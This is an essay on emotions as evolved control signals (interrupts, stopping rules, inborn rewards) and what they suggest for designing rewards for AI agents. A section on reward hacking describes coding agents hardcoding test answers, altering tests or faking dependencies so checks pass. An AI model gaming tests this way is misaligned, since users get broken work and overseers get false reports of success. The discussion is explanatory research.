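# Emotions as evolved control signals, and what they can teach about designing rewards for AI

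## What emotions, rewards and reward hacking are

Emotions such as fear, anger and joy are short-lived states that change an animal's attention, body, actions and learning together. A frightened deer, for example, stops grazing, runs, and avoids the meadow for a while. Many neuroscientists and psychologists think emotions evolved to control behaviour.

Engineers train some artificial agents by reward, a numerical score for what happens to the agent. Some of these agents find ways to collect the score without doing the job. Others learn little because the score comes only at the end of a long task. Animals learn from rewards too, and they manage long tasks, such as raising young, with no designer to correct them. We need to know what emotions do before we can tell whether they help animals manage this, and whether engineers can borrow anything from them.

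### Emotion, mood, valence and feeling

An emotion starts with an event that matters to the organism. In *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) describe a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the situation dangerous, the heart speeds up, the eyes widen, attention sharpens and the body gets ready to flee. Baciadonna and colleagues set conscious experience aside and look for features that separate an emotion from a reflex: the state outlasts its trigger, grows with the trigger's strength and carries over to similar situations. Even fruit flies show some of these features. When Gibson and colleagues passed a shadow over flies, the flies' reactions grew with the threat and outlasted it, and repeated shadows drove them off their food.

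Different emotions correspond fairly well to what has happened to a reward. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) links happiness to getting a reward, fear to the prospect of a punishment and relief to the end of one. Losing a reward brings anger if the animal can do something about it, and sadness if it cannot.

A mood lasts longer than an emotion and reflects many recent events, so a person can be low after a bad week without being low about anything in particular. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Animals cannot report it, but Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, infer it from how hard an animal will work to get or escape something. A feeling is the conscious experience of any of these states. Some theorists refuse to separate emotion from feeling, and *The Challenge of "Defining"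 Emotions* rejects the idea of unconscious emotions. An engineer can leave that dispute open, because a control signal works through its effects, whether or not it is felt.

Valence, or how good or bad a person feels, is different from reward. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) had 101 people choose between pairs of images that won or lost them up to five dollars, and regularly asked them how they felt. Their ratings depended on the money, on whether it beat their expectations, and on what the other image would have paid, so the same two dollars could please or annoy them. Across three such tasks, people were also more likely to return to options that had made them feel better, even after accounting for what those options had paid.

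### Learning from reward, with two fruit trees

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to the learner. Suppose an animal lives beside a tree that yields 4 ripe fruits per visit. A second tree yields 6, but it is two steps away across open ground with no food. Each fruit counts as one unit of reward.

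To compare the trees, the animal needs a way to weigh fruit now against fruit later. The usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the far tree is worth 0.9² × 6 = 4.86, more than the near tree's 4. For a less patient animal with γ = 0.8, the far tree is worth only 0.8² × 6 = 3.84, so the near tree is better.

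The animal does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. Its value function is its running estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A situation can have high value even if it brings no reward itself. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which almost nobody enjoys for its own sake but which leads to coffee. The bare path to the far tree has value in the same way.

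The simplest rule for correcting an estimate is

V ← V + α(r − V)

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. The learning rate α sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. If the animal expects 4 fruits from the near tree but finds 8 because a warm spell has ripened the crop, then with α = 0.25 the new estimate is 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5, already above the 4.86 of the far tree. Two more visits with 8 fruits raise it to 5.75 and then to about 6.31, and the error gets smaller each time. With α = 1 the estimate would jump to 8 after the first visit, and one lucky day would erase everything the animal had learned before. With α = 0.01 it would rise only to 4.04, too slow a change for the animal to adjust its habits before the season ended.

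However, the far tree had the higher estimate before the warm spell, so an animal that always followed its best estimate would never have visited the near tree and found the ripe fruit. The animal has to explore, which means sometimes taking an option that looks worse.

Haas recounts that researchers in the mid-1990s found that a rule closely related to this one describes how dopamine neurons fire in the mammalian brain.

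### Fitness, inborn reward and learned value

Arguments about emotion often confuse three quantities, all of which are at work in the animal under the tree. Fitness is reproductive success. Natural selection acts on it, but no animal receives it as a signal while learning. The reward function is the set of inborn drives that make sweet fruit good and pain bad. Rolls estimates that there are around a hundred such basic rewards and punishers, each involving different genes. Learned values are what the animal has worked out from experience, such as that the near tree is worth visiting.

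A researcher writes a machine's reward function, but no one does this for an animal. Haas notes that the taste of an apple is only a sensation, which something in the brain has to turn into a reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat this as a design problem that evolution has to solve, where the goal is a set of inborn rewards that lead to evolutionary success across the environments an animal may meet. In this analogy, the AI designer's intention corresponds to fitness, and the reward function corresponds to the animal's inborn drives.

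The distinction matters because errors in value and errors in reward are corrected differently. If frost kills the near tree, the animal's value estimate is wrong, and a few visits without food will correct it. Suppose instead that a shrub appears whose berries are sweet but contain no nourishment. The animal learns, correctly, that the shrub provides a lot of sweetness, so it can starve even though its value function is accurate. More learning from the same reward will not prevent this, but an opposing drive, such as hunger, might. *Consciousness at sea* cites Veit's view that valence evolved as a common currency reflecting the fitness of alternative actions. Valence may reflect fitness for the foods an animal's ancestors ate but not for the shrub.

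### Where an emotion-like signal could sit

There are several ways to give an agent something like fear. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) sorts 52 papers partly by where the emotion enters the learning loop, and the papers differ widely on this. Four places matter most for a designer. To compare them, we can add a hawk that hunts over the open ground between the two trees.

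Fear could be part of the reward. Each time the animal sees the hawk's shadow, it receives −5, in addition to any reward for food. Moerland and colleagues found many agents of this type, often with homeostatic rewards, which are given for moving an internal quantity towards a set point. If the set point for energy is 10 and the animal is at 4, a meal worth 4 units cuts the shortfall from 6 to 2 and earns a reward of 4. A second such meal takes the animal to 12, which is still 2 away from the set point, and earns nothing. A third takes it 4 units further away and earns −4. A designer who adds emotion in this way is writing a new reward function, and can get it wrong like any other. For example, an agent that loses points for seeing the shadow may learn to look at the ground instead of avoiding the hawk.

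Fear could instead be a value estimate, a forecast that the open ground leads to trouble. Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, similarly describe happiness and sadness as part of how an animal learns to predict outcomes. Most learning agents already have a value function, so renaming part of it "fear" adds nothing unless the forecast also improves. In one possible improvement, described by Moerland and colleagues, Salichs and Malfaz built an agent whose fear of a situation is the worst value it has ever assigned to that situation. A single hawk attack would barely affect an average over fifty crossings, but this agent would still remember it as the worst case.

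A further option is to let fear change the settings of the learner, such as its learning rate, its patience or its willingness to explore. Von Haugwitz and colleagues, in another system from the same survey, set the discount factor to 1 minus the level of fear. In the example, a rise in fear from 0.1 to 0.2 takes γ from 0.9 to 0.8, and that alone keeps the animal at the near tree. Mood may belong here too. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, point out that rain can make every tree in an area more fruitful at once. A run of good surprises lifts the animal's mood, the good mood makes each fruit seem a little better than it is, and estimates for all the trees catch up faster. If 8 fruits count as 9, the first update above gives 5.25 instead of 5. Strictly speaking, this mood works by distorting the reward that goes into the update, so the border with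 the first option is thin. But its purpose is faster learning about the same fruit. The designer's job with signals of this type is mostly tuning, and bad tuning produces an agent that is sluggish, jumpy or short-sighted. (Discounting needs extra care, since it also changes which plan counts as best.)

Finally, fear could be an interrupt, a signal that suspends what the animal is doing so that it can deal with something more urgent. The animal drops the fruit and runs before it has revised any estimate. In two robot systems in the survey, by Tsankova and by Hasson and colleagues, high frustration makes the robot switch to another behaviour. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* describes a related effect in people, whose emotions redirect their goals and narrow the actions they consider. An engineer can add an interrupt without changing the reward function, but must choose what triggers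 it and how easily, because false alarms waste time and missed alarms can be fatal. If interruptions reduce the reward of an agent that is still training, it can learn to avoid triggering the alarm instead of avoiding the danger.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward function, or on the test that stands for it, in a way its designer did not want. Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the agent earns 1 if the function passes three tests and 0 otherwise. The agent can hack this reward by reading the three lists in the tests and storing the three answers. The function then passes but cannot sort any other list. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites hardcoded answers like these and changes to the tests as typical cases. It also reports a less obvious case, in which the agent wrote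 a replacement for missing software that a task needed, and the tests passed only because of the replacement. Researchers now measure how often language models do such things.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the problem in symbols. Let r\* be what the developer actually wants and r̃ the proxy that training uses. The gap between them is

Δ = r\* − r̃

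For the honest sorting function, r\* and r̃ are both 1, so the gap is 0. For the hack, r\* is 0 and r̃ is 1, so the gap is −1. Training uses only r̃, which is the same for both, so it doesn't favour the honest function. The agent will probably learn whichever one it finds more easily. Some researchers define reward hacking more narrowly. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which Wang and colleagues cite, an agent hacks its reward only when increasing the proxy reduces true performance.

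More tests would catch the stored answers, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that tests cannot establish how an agent arrived at a program repair that passes them. The agent may have found the original human repair in the project's records. The code is then fine, but the agent has learned to look for leaked answers.

An agent can hack its reward even when its value function is very accurate, just as the animal at the sweet shrub was right that the shrub was sweet. So we shouldn't expect an emotion-like signal to stop reward hacking if it only makes value estimates more accurate. Such a signal could well speed up the hacking.

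### Why late reward is hard

If the far tree is at the end of a path with twenty forks, and one wrong turn means no fruit, an animal that chooses at random reaches the tree about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Until then it has no reward to learn from. A walk with one wrong turn earns the same zero reward as a walk with twenty, so the animal can't tell from the reward which turn was wrong.

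Success does not settle matters at once either. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results for a family of methods that learn from the change between one prediction and the next, without waiting for the final outcome. If Monday's forecast gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain and Tuesday's gives it 60%, the forecaster can lower Monday's figure on Tuesday. For the animal, the update becomes

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

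where V′ is the estimate for the next situation along the path. In the simplest version, with all estimates starting at zero, the first success raises the value of the last fork only. The second success reaches the fork before it, and the news needs twenty successful walks to reach the start. Even then, with γ = 0.9, six fruits at the end of twenty steps are worth about 0.73 at the beginning.

A coding agent that works for hours and then gets a single pass or fail is in much the same position. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way. The extra rewards help, but each one is a new proxy. An animal that gets a berry at every correct fork may do better by circling back through the same fork than by going on to the tree.

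The practical question is whether emotions can help with any of these problems. In specifying a reward, it would be useful to know whether inborn drives, which are many and often stop being rewarding once the animal has had enough, are a better model than a single score to maximize. For long tasks, the hope is that an agent could use something like frustration or mood to judge its progress well before the final result and to decide when to give up on a plan. Reward hacking is the hardest test, because animals have emotions and still eat the sweet berries.

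## Theories of emotion as interruption and prioritization

Early programs that simulated human thinking worked on one goal until they finished. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thinking serves several motives at once and involves emotion from the start. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that people and programs differed in this way but thought two mechanisms could account for much of the difference: rules for when to stop pursuing a goal, and an interrupt mechanism, which he identified with emotion.

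### One processor and many needs

Simon started from the fact that people can attend to very little at a time. He estimated that the mental processes running in any tenth of a second affect only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. He thought a mind with many parts working in parallel would still have this limit, because parts that depend on each other need a coordinator, which has to handle things one at a time. Most actions also occupy much of the body. The animal from the previous section, for example, cannot walk to both fruit trees at once.

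The simplest way for such an animal to meet several needs is to queue them. If it gets thirsty while eating, it finishes the meal and then looks for water. According to Simon, this works as long as the needs together take up a small part of the available time and each one arises well before it must be met. An animal that can survive six hours after it first feels thirsty, and that usually finds water within two, has four hours to spare. A fixed timetable would also work for needs that return regularly, such as sleep. One activity can also satisfy several requirements at once. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork.

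So far the animal does not need emotions, but it runs into trouble when some goals have deadlines. If a hawk appears when the animal still has ten minutes of eating to do, escaping goes to the end of the queue, and the hawk strikes long before the animal tries to escape.

Simon argued that an animal needs an interrupt system to meet deadlines like this. While the animal works on its current goal, some process must check for trouble constantly, or nearly so, and be able to suspend the goal when it finds something urgent. Afterwards the animal can resume what it was doing or drop it.

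Simon listed three classes of urgent need. Some come from uncertain events in the environment, such as a loud noise that warns of danger. Others come from the body, usually when a supply is about to run out. The rest come from memory, as when a thought makes a person anxious although nothing has happened. For bodily needs, he proposed that a drive grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts current activity once it passes a threshold. Drives with smaller reserves should grow faster, so an animal that stores less water than food should get thirsty sooner than it gets hungry.

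Simon thought interruptions usually help. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft responds with a long, organized series of actions. But an alarm that is both intense and persistent does harm, because it keeps interrupting the response to it. Interruptions become rarer with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk. Simon therefore expected strong emotion mostly in unfamiliar situations and around other people, who are the least predictable part of anyone's surroundings.

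He also predicted that a strong drive makes an animal harder to interrupt. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it will get an electric shock, but a hungrier rat should notice and learn less about the shocks. If the same is true of artificial agents, a very large reward for finishing a task could make them worse at noticing that something has gone wrong.

### Knowing when to stop

Often nothing urgent interrupts the agent, but it isn't making progress. Simon had four rules for ending a goal. With achievement, the agent stops when it has what it wanted, such as a proof of a theorem. With satisficing, it stops when the result is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn. With impatience, it stops after a set amount of time and may take the best option it has found. With discouragement, it stops after every method in a certain set has failed. Control then returns to the larger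 goal that this one was serving.

A coding agent might have to make a program pass ten tests and be stuck at nine after an hour. If achievement is its only stopping rule, it can't stop until the tenth test passes. If that test is faulty, cheating may be the only way to pass it. With the other rules, the agent could deliver the program with nine passes if nine are good enough, or deliver its best version after two hours and report the failure. If it became discouraged, it would return to the larger goal, and could then try a different design or ask the user whether the test is right.

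These rules give the agent an honest way out, but training has to make the honest way worth taking. If the agent earns 1 for ten passes and 0 for anything else, a truthful report of failure earns as little as doing no work at all. (A later section looks at how a language model responds to repeated failure.)

Simon did not say how many failures should discourage an agent, but we can work out an example. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a repair exists, and that if one exists, each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. The first attempt therefore has a 25% chance of success. Each failure is evidence that there is nothing to find:

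| Failures so far | Chance that a repair exists | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

If success brings a reward of 12 and each attempt carries a penalty of 1, the third attempt is worth making, since its expected reward is 12 × 1/10 = 1.2. The fourth is not, since its expected reward is 12 × 1/18, or about 0.67. The agent should give up after three failures, even though a repair may still exist. An agent that began 90% sure that a repair existed would still put the chance at 53% after three failures, and should carry on. So an overconfident agent will waste time on hopeless tasks even if its stopping rule is perfect.

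### Why most alarms should be false

An interrupt also needs a threshold. Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, argued in *The Smoke Detector Principle* (2001) that natural selection should often favor a low one, because a false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed threat.

Suppose running away does 1 unit of harm, staying put when there is a predator does 100, and running always works. If the probability of a predator is p, staying does 100p units of harm on average. Running is better whenever 100p is more than 1, or p is above 1%.

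Suppose the animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, each with a 2% chance of being a predator. If it runs every time, it loses 1,000 units, 1 for each run. If it never runs, it meets about 20 predators and loses about 2,000 units, 100 for each predator. Running every time is the better policy, even though about 980 of the alarms are false.

The threshold would rise to 2% if running prevented only half the harm, and to 10% if the loss from running were 10 instead of 1. A theorist who doesn't measure these losses can use the principle to justify almost any amount of anxiety. An animal that runs from every rustle also never finds out which ones were the wind, so it may go on believing in the 2% risk after the predators have left.

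On long tasks, how the agent resumes work after an alarm matters most. If a task has 100 steps and each step has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the agent finishes without an alarm only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If it has to start over after each alarm, it will need about 327 steps on average to finish. An agent that can pick up where it left off loses little, since it deals with about two alarms per task. A designer who wants a sensitive alarm should therefore make sure the agent can save its progress.

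### From an alarm to a coordinated state

Simon's theory explains little about where new goals come from. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher addressed this question in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981). They argued that a robot with many motives and limited powers in a changing world would need mechanisms that generate new motives and let them disturb what the robot is already doing. These mechanisms would also produce emotions, they argued, so a designer could build an emotional robot without intending to.

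*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) focuses more on what follows the interruption. In its example, a person watching television alone in the house hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing, but the person then stays watchful for a while, which the interruption by itself does not explain.

They proposed that the mind uses two kinds of internal signal. One kind has content, such as the information that a door has opened. Emotion signals have no content. They spread through the whole system, turn some processes on and others off, and then hold the system in that mode. This is crude but fast, because the person can get ready to act before working out what the noise was. Oatley and Johnson-Laird suggested at least five such modes, each suited to something that happens again and again in the course of plans:

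| Emotion | What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Subgoals are going well | Continue, with changes where necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or its goal has gone | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the animal's safety | Stop and watch, or escape |
| Anger | Something blocks an active plan | Try harder, or attack |
| Disgust | Food tastes bad | Reject it or withdraw |

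Most of these events change how likely the plan is to succeed, and a learning agent already tracks something similar in its value function. But the agent can't choose a response from a fall in value alone. The near fruit tree becomes less valuable if a branch blocks the path, if frost kills the tree, or if a hawk settles in it. The animal should push past the branch, forget about the dead tree, and hide from the hawk. All three events might lower the value from 4 to 1, so an agent that looked only at this number could not tell them apart. I think this is the best reason to want several emotion-like signals instead of one.

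A mode also differs from a reflex because it leaves the animal a small set of options, such as freezing, fleeing or fighting. Not every setback should trigger a mode. Oatley and Johnson-Laird compare two computer programmers. The experienced one sees a bug as a local problem, patches it and stays happy. The novice gets anxious or angry when faced with a computer that is waiting for input, not knowing what to do or whether the mistake lies in the last command or the whole approach. A coding agent could likewise patch small errors as they come and reconsider its plan only when patches stop working.

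John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, greatly extended the list of things that an emotion changes. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions and Their Relationship to Internal Regulatory Variables* (2008), they describe the mind as a collection of programs that evolved for different problems, such as sleeping, finding food and choosing a mate. These programs can interfere with each other. For example, an animal that falls asleep on schedule while a predator approaches is likely to be killed. Tooby and Cosmides see an emotion as a program that coordinates the others. When someone walking alone at night suspects they are being stalked, their hearing sharpens, their hunger fades, safety takes priority over other goals, and places to hide come to mind.

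On this account, each emotion fits a situation that ancestors met often enough for selection to act on it. A software agent has no such ancestry, so its designer would have to find the recurring situations another way, perhaps in records of past failures. The agent would have no prepared response to a new kind of problem.

In *Algorithms for Survival* (2017), Dominik Bach and Peter Dayan explain why prepared responses are useful. Decision theory can define the best action near a predator, but the calculation is far too long for any brain. For example, the path with twenty forks from the previous section has more than a million routes, so an animal that could check 1,000 per second would need about 17 minutes. Bach and Dayan conjecture that brains instead rely on pre-programmed algorithms that give approximate answers, and that these produce emotional behaviour. A rule such as "run if the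 hawk is close, freeze if it is far away" takes a single comparison. Their approach also lets researchers calculate the best action in simple cases and see how far an animal's behaviour departs from it.

The theories above all concern moments of urgency or failure. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, asks how an agent should divide its time when nothing is wrong. His example is an agent that chooses which game to play next. After each game, it rates the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The agent also has a "character", a target mix of these experiences, and it chooses games to bring its actual mix close to the target.

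For example, let the target be 50% satisfying, 40% challenging and 10% boring. Go gives this agent a mix of 30%, 60% and 10%, and chess gives it 70%, 20% and 10%. Gros measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the target share of each experience and pᵢ the actual share. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.09 if the agent plays only Go and 0.11 if it plays only chess. If it divides its time equally, the mix matches the target exactly and D is 0.

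Gros's agent has a reason to vary its activities, much as homeostatic reward gives an animal a reason to stop eating, whereas an agent that only maximized satisfaction would play chess forever. Gros's agent would also gain little from seeking out weak opponents, because easy wins are boring. But the target mix does not ensure that the activities are useful to anyone else, and someone still has to choose the target. Gros has proposed this framework but not tested it.

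### Evidence from noradrenaline

These are arguments from function, which start with a problem and describe something that would solve it. Such an argument can show, without any experiment, that an agent with limited attention, several needs and unpredictable deadlines will miss some deadlines unless it can interrupt itself. This holds for software as well as animals. It holds less strongly for an agent that can run copies of itself, although copies that edit the same program still need a coordinator, as Simon said of parallel minds.

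The argument cannot show that animals use emotions for this purpose. Oatley and Johnson-Laird recount that Darwin thought emotional expressions were leftovers from evolution or childhood habit and might do nothing for adults. To find out what animals do, researchers have to record their brain activity and interfere with it. The argument also cannot show that an engineer should copy emotions. An ordinary computer, which nobody thinks has emotions, meets both of Simon's requirements when it responds to a keypress.

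One candidate for the interrupt is noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, sends to most of the brain. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, Dayan and Yu proposed that brief bursts of it work like a computer's interrupt signal. A computer's interrupt only has to reach the central processor, but processing in the brain is spread out, so an interrupt there would have to reach many regions, as noradrenaline does.

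Their main evidence comes from monkeys that held down a bar, released it for a reward when they saw a target, and kept holding it when they saw a distractor. In the model, 20% of trials have a target, so a distractor is the default expectation. The size of the burst is

P(target, given what the monkey has seen) / P(target)

This ratio starts at 0.2/0.2 = 1 and reaches 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 when the monkey is 95% sure and lets go. If half the trials had targets, it would reach only 1.9. The recordings fit this pattern fairly well. The cells fired for targets but not for distractors, and they fired less when targets were common. Rarity alone did not cause the firing, since the cells did not respond to rare distractors. Their response to targets also disappeared when the monkey did not need to act.

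The fit is weaker evidence than it may look, because Dayan and Yu set some features of the model by hand, including how the signal falls after a response. There are also other explanations of the same cells' activity. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* describes the adaptive gain theory, in which bursts help an animal with its current task and steady high activity encourages it to explore. The recordings support an interrupt signal, but they don't establish a link to fear or anger, because a monkey that lets go of a bar for a reward is not obviously having an emotion.

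Research on people also supports this. *Phasic norepinephrine is a neural interrupt signal for unexpected events* (2019) used pupil size as an indirect measure of norepinephrine while people heard rapid sequences of tones. When the tones were irrelevant to what people were doing, their pupils widened if a regular pattern suddenly broke down, but not if a pattern emerged from random tones.

Experiments that change the signal are more convincing. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, researchers moved the rewards in a maze and inhibited the locus coeruleus cells that project to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in adjusting behaviour. The rats got stuck in repetitive choices, as Simon's theory would predict for an animal with a weakened interrupt.

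An experiment on young zebrafish comes closer to his rule of discouragement. These fish swim to hold their position when the scene below them moves. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) fixed the fish in place with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. At first, each swim shifted the stripes as if the fish had moved forward. When the researchers removed this effect, the fish swam harder for a time and then stopped for tens of seconds.

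Noradrenaline cells drove both stages. When Chen and colleagues activated the cells with light, motor circuits became more active and then went quiet. Blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor with a drug reduced the extra effort, while blocking another type left the effort intact but made the fish less likely to give up. Giving up also depended on astroglia, which are brain cells other than neurons. They released a substance that turned into adenosine, which activated neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish more persistent.

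The fish tried harder and then gave up, which is the order we would expect from Oatley and Johnson-Laird's table if anger gave way to sadness, though the experiment can be described without either word. Effort and quitting have partly separate controls, which is useful to an engineer because it may be possible to adjust one without the other. The experiment did not test whether the fish quit at the best moment. The cells were in a different part of the hindbrain from the locus coeruleus.

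Newer work suggests that the idea of a single alarm for the whole brain is too simple. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, traced 132 noradrenaline cells in the locus coeruleus of mice and found that most of them served a limited set of regions. They also recorded from mice that chose between two spouts whose chances of giving water kept changing. Of 241 cells, 240 fired more after the cue to choose, which looks like a general alert. But cells in the upper part of the locus coeruleus, which mainly supply the front of the brain, tended to fire more when a mouse switched spouts. Cells lower down tended to be more active before trials that the mouse ignored.

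The cells that project to the cortex also carried a reward prediction error, the signal that corrects value estimates. So the same cells seem to be involved in both changing behavior and learning from the result. Simon treated interruption and learning as separate processes, but this brain system does not separate them neatly. An engineer can still build them separately.

### If emotions are not built-in circuits

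LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, rejects the idea that circuits like these are emotions. He wants researchers to stop asking whether animals feel what people feel and to study the "survival circuits" that people share with other animals. These circuits handle functions such as defence and feeding. LeDoux argues that a circuit that makes a rat freeze is not a fear circuit, because fear is a conscious experience.

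Functionalists reply by defining emotions by what they do. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, treat them as internal states that researchers can study without settling whether the animal feels anything. They also argue that the most direct way to find out whether these states cause behaviour or merely result from it is to experiment on animals whose genes are easy to manipulate, such as fruit flies. An engineer can leave this causal question open, like the earlier dispute over feeling, because a survival circuit that interrupts feeding when a hawk appears still performs the function Simon described.

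Lisa Feldman Barrett's objection has more practical consequences. She thinks the brain constructs each instance of emotion when it is needed, partly from learned concepts, and has no dedicated circuit for fear or anger. *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* (Barrett and Finlay, 2018) argues that even simple defensive reactions are more flexible than they seem. A young zebrafish can flip away from an approaching predator in under 24 milliseconds. With about 50 milliseconds more, it relies less on the cells that produce this flip, and its escape becomes harder to predict. With up to 200 milliseconds, it can take hiding places into account. This flexibility matters because predators learn to anticipate prey that always react the same way. Barrett and Finlay add that laboratories make reactions look more fixed than they are, since an animal alone in a bare box has few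 options.

If Barrett is right, the theories that assign each emotion its own signal or program are hard to defend, and the table of five emotions is a poor guide for designing a machine. *The Emergence of Emotion* takes the middle position that emotions can be both evolved and constructed. People have similar bodies and face similar problems, so they may end up in similar emotional states without having a separate program for each.

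Simon's argument does not depend on dedicated circuits, but Barrett and Finlay's work suggests a way to challenge it. They describe animals as constantly weighing the costs and benefits of fleeing, feeding and caring for young, and an animal that does this may not need a separate interrupt. Their own zebrafish example counts against this, because a fish with 24 milliseconds to respond can consider less than one with 200. Something has to cut the weighing short when time runs out. How the response should then be chosen remains open. An engineer could give an agent a few alarms with prepared responses, or one general system that assembles a response from whatever it has time to consider. Only a test on the same tasks would show which works better.

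## Models of why evolved rewards differ from reproductive success

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals' inborn rewards are for food, warmth, sex and play. Singh and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating. Inborn rewards differ from reproductive success partly because births are few and come late in life, so a reward for offspring would be rare and delayed. But in computer models, the best inborn reward differs from fitness even when fitness rises with every meal, because of the learner's limits.

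### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh and colleagues treat the choice of an inborn reward as a search. They take a learner, a range of environments it might be born into, and a list of possible reward functions. The learner lives many simulated lives with each reward function, and the winner is the one that gives the highest fitness on average. In symbols:

rₒₚₜ = arg max 𝔼[F(h)] over all r in R, with M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

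Here R is the list of reward functions, A(r) is the learner when it has reward function r, and M is an environment drawn at random from the range P. The history h records everything that happens in one life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. Suppose half of all animals are born in forest and half in grassland. A reward function that leads to 10 offspring in forest and 2 in grassland averages 6 offspring, so it is worse than one that leads to 7 in both.

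Singh and colleagues expected the winning reward to reflect facts that hold in every environment, such as that sweet fruit is food. They expected the agent to learn facts that differ from life to life, such as where the trees are.

The list R always includes the reward that equals fitness as it accrues, so the winning reward cannot do worse than that one. The experiments test whether it does better.

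### Boxes, worms and water

The first test world was a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always held food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box stayed open for ten steps on average. Each meal added 1 to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box.

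Over lives of 10,000 steps, the best reward based on fitness alone gave 0.7 for a meal and −0.005 for each hungry step. The best reward overall also rewarded meals, but it added 0.1 or 0.2 whenever a hungry agent opened a box, and it gave more for a meal when both boxes were open. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, and ate less.

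In a harsher version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The winning reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 for almost everything else. The smaller penalty was enough to make the agents play with the boxes, so they had already learned where to go when food appeared.

Some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but agents with these rewards didn't stop to eat. A reward for opening boxes is a proxy, so an agent can hack it. The winning version worked because the search had tuned the size of the bonus according to how often the agents ate.

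The second world had three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It planned its moves with a model learned from experience, and the model had a flaw: it took no account of where the agent had already looked. The reward was

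r = β₁ × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second part is a taste for novelty. It is 0 for an action the agent has just repeated and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
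| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. After eating at the end of one corridor, it expected more food there, the one place where the next worm never appears. The best reward gave the agent about six times as much for an action it had not taken for ten steps as for being fed (0.89 against 0.147). This agent had the same faulty expectations, but the reward for actions it had not taken recently kept it moving. Without some reward for food, it would still have eaten only by accident.

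The best reward function can also reward or penalize something that doesn't directly affect fitness. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Fitness peaked when the reward for being thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for not being thirsty, and reward functions that made water too attractive produced agents that drank a lot and ate little.

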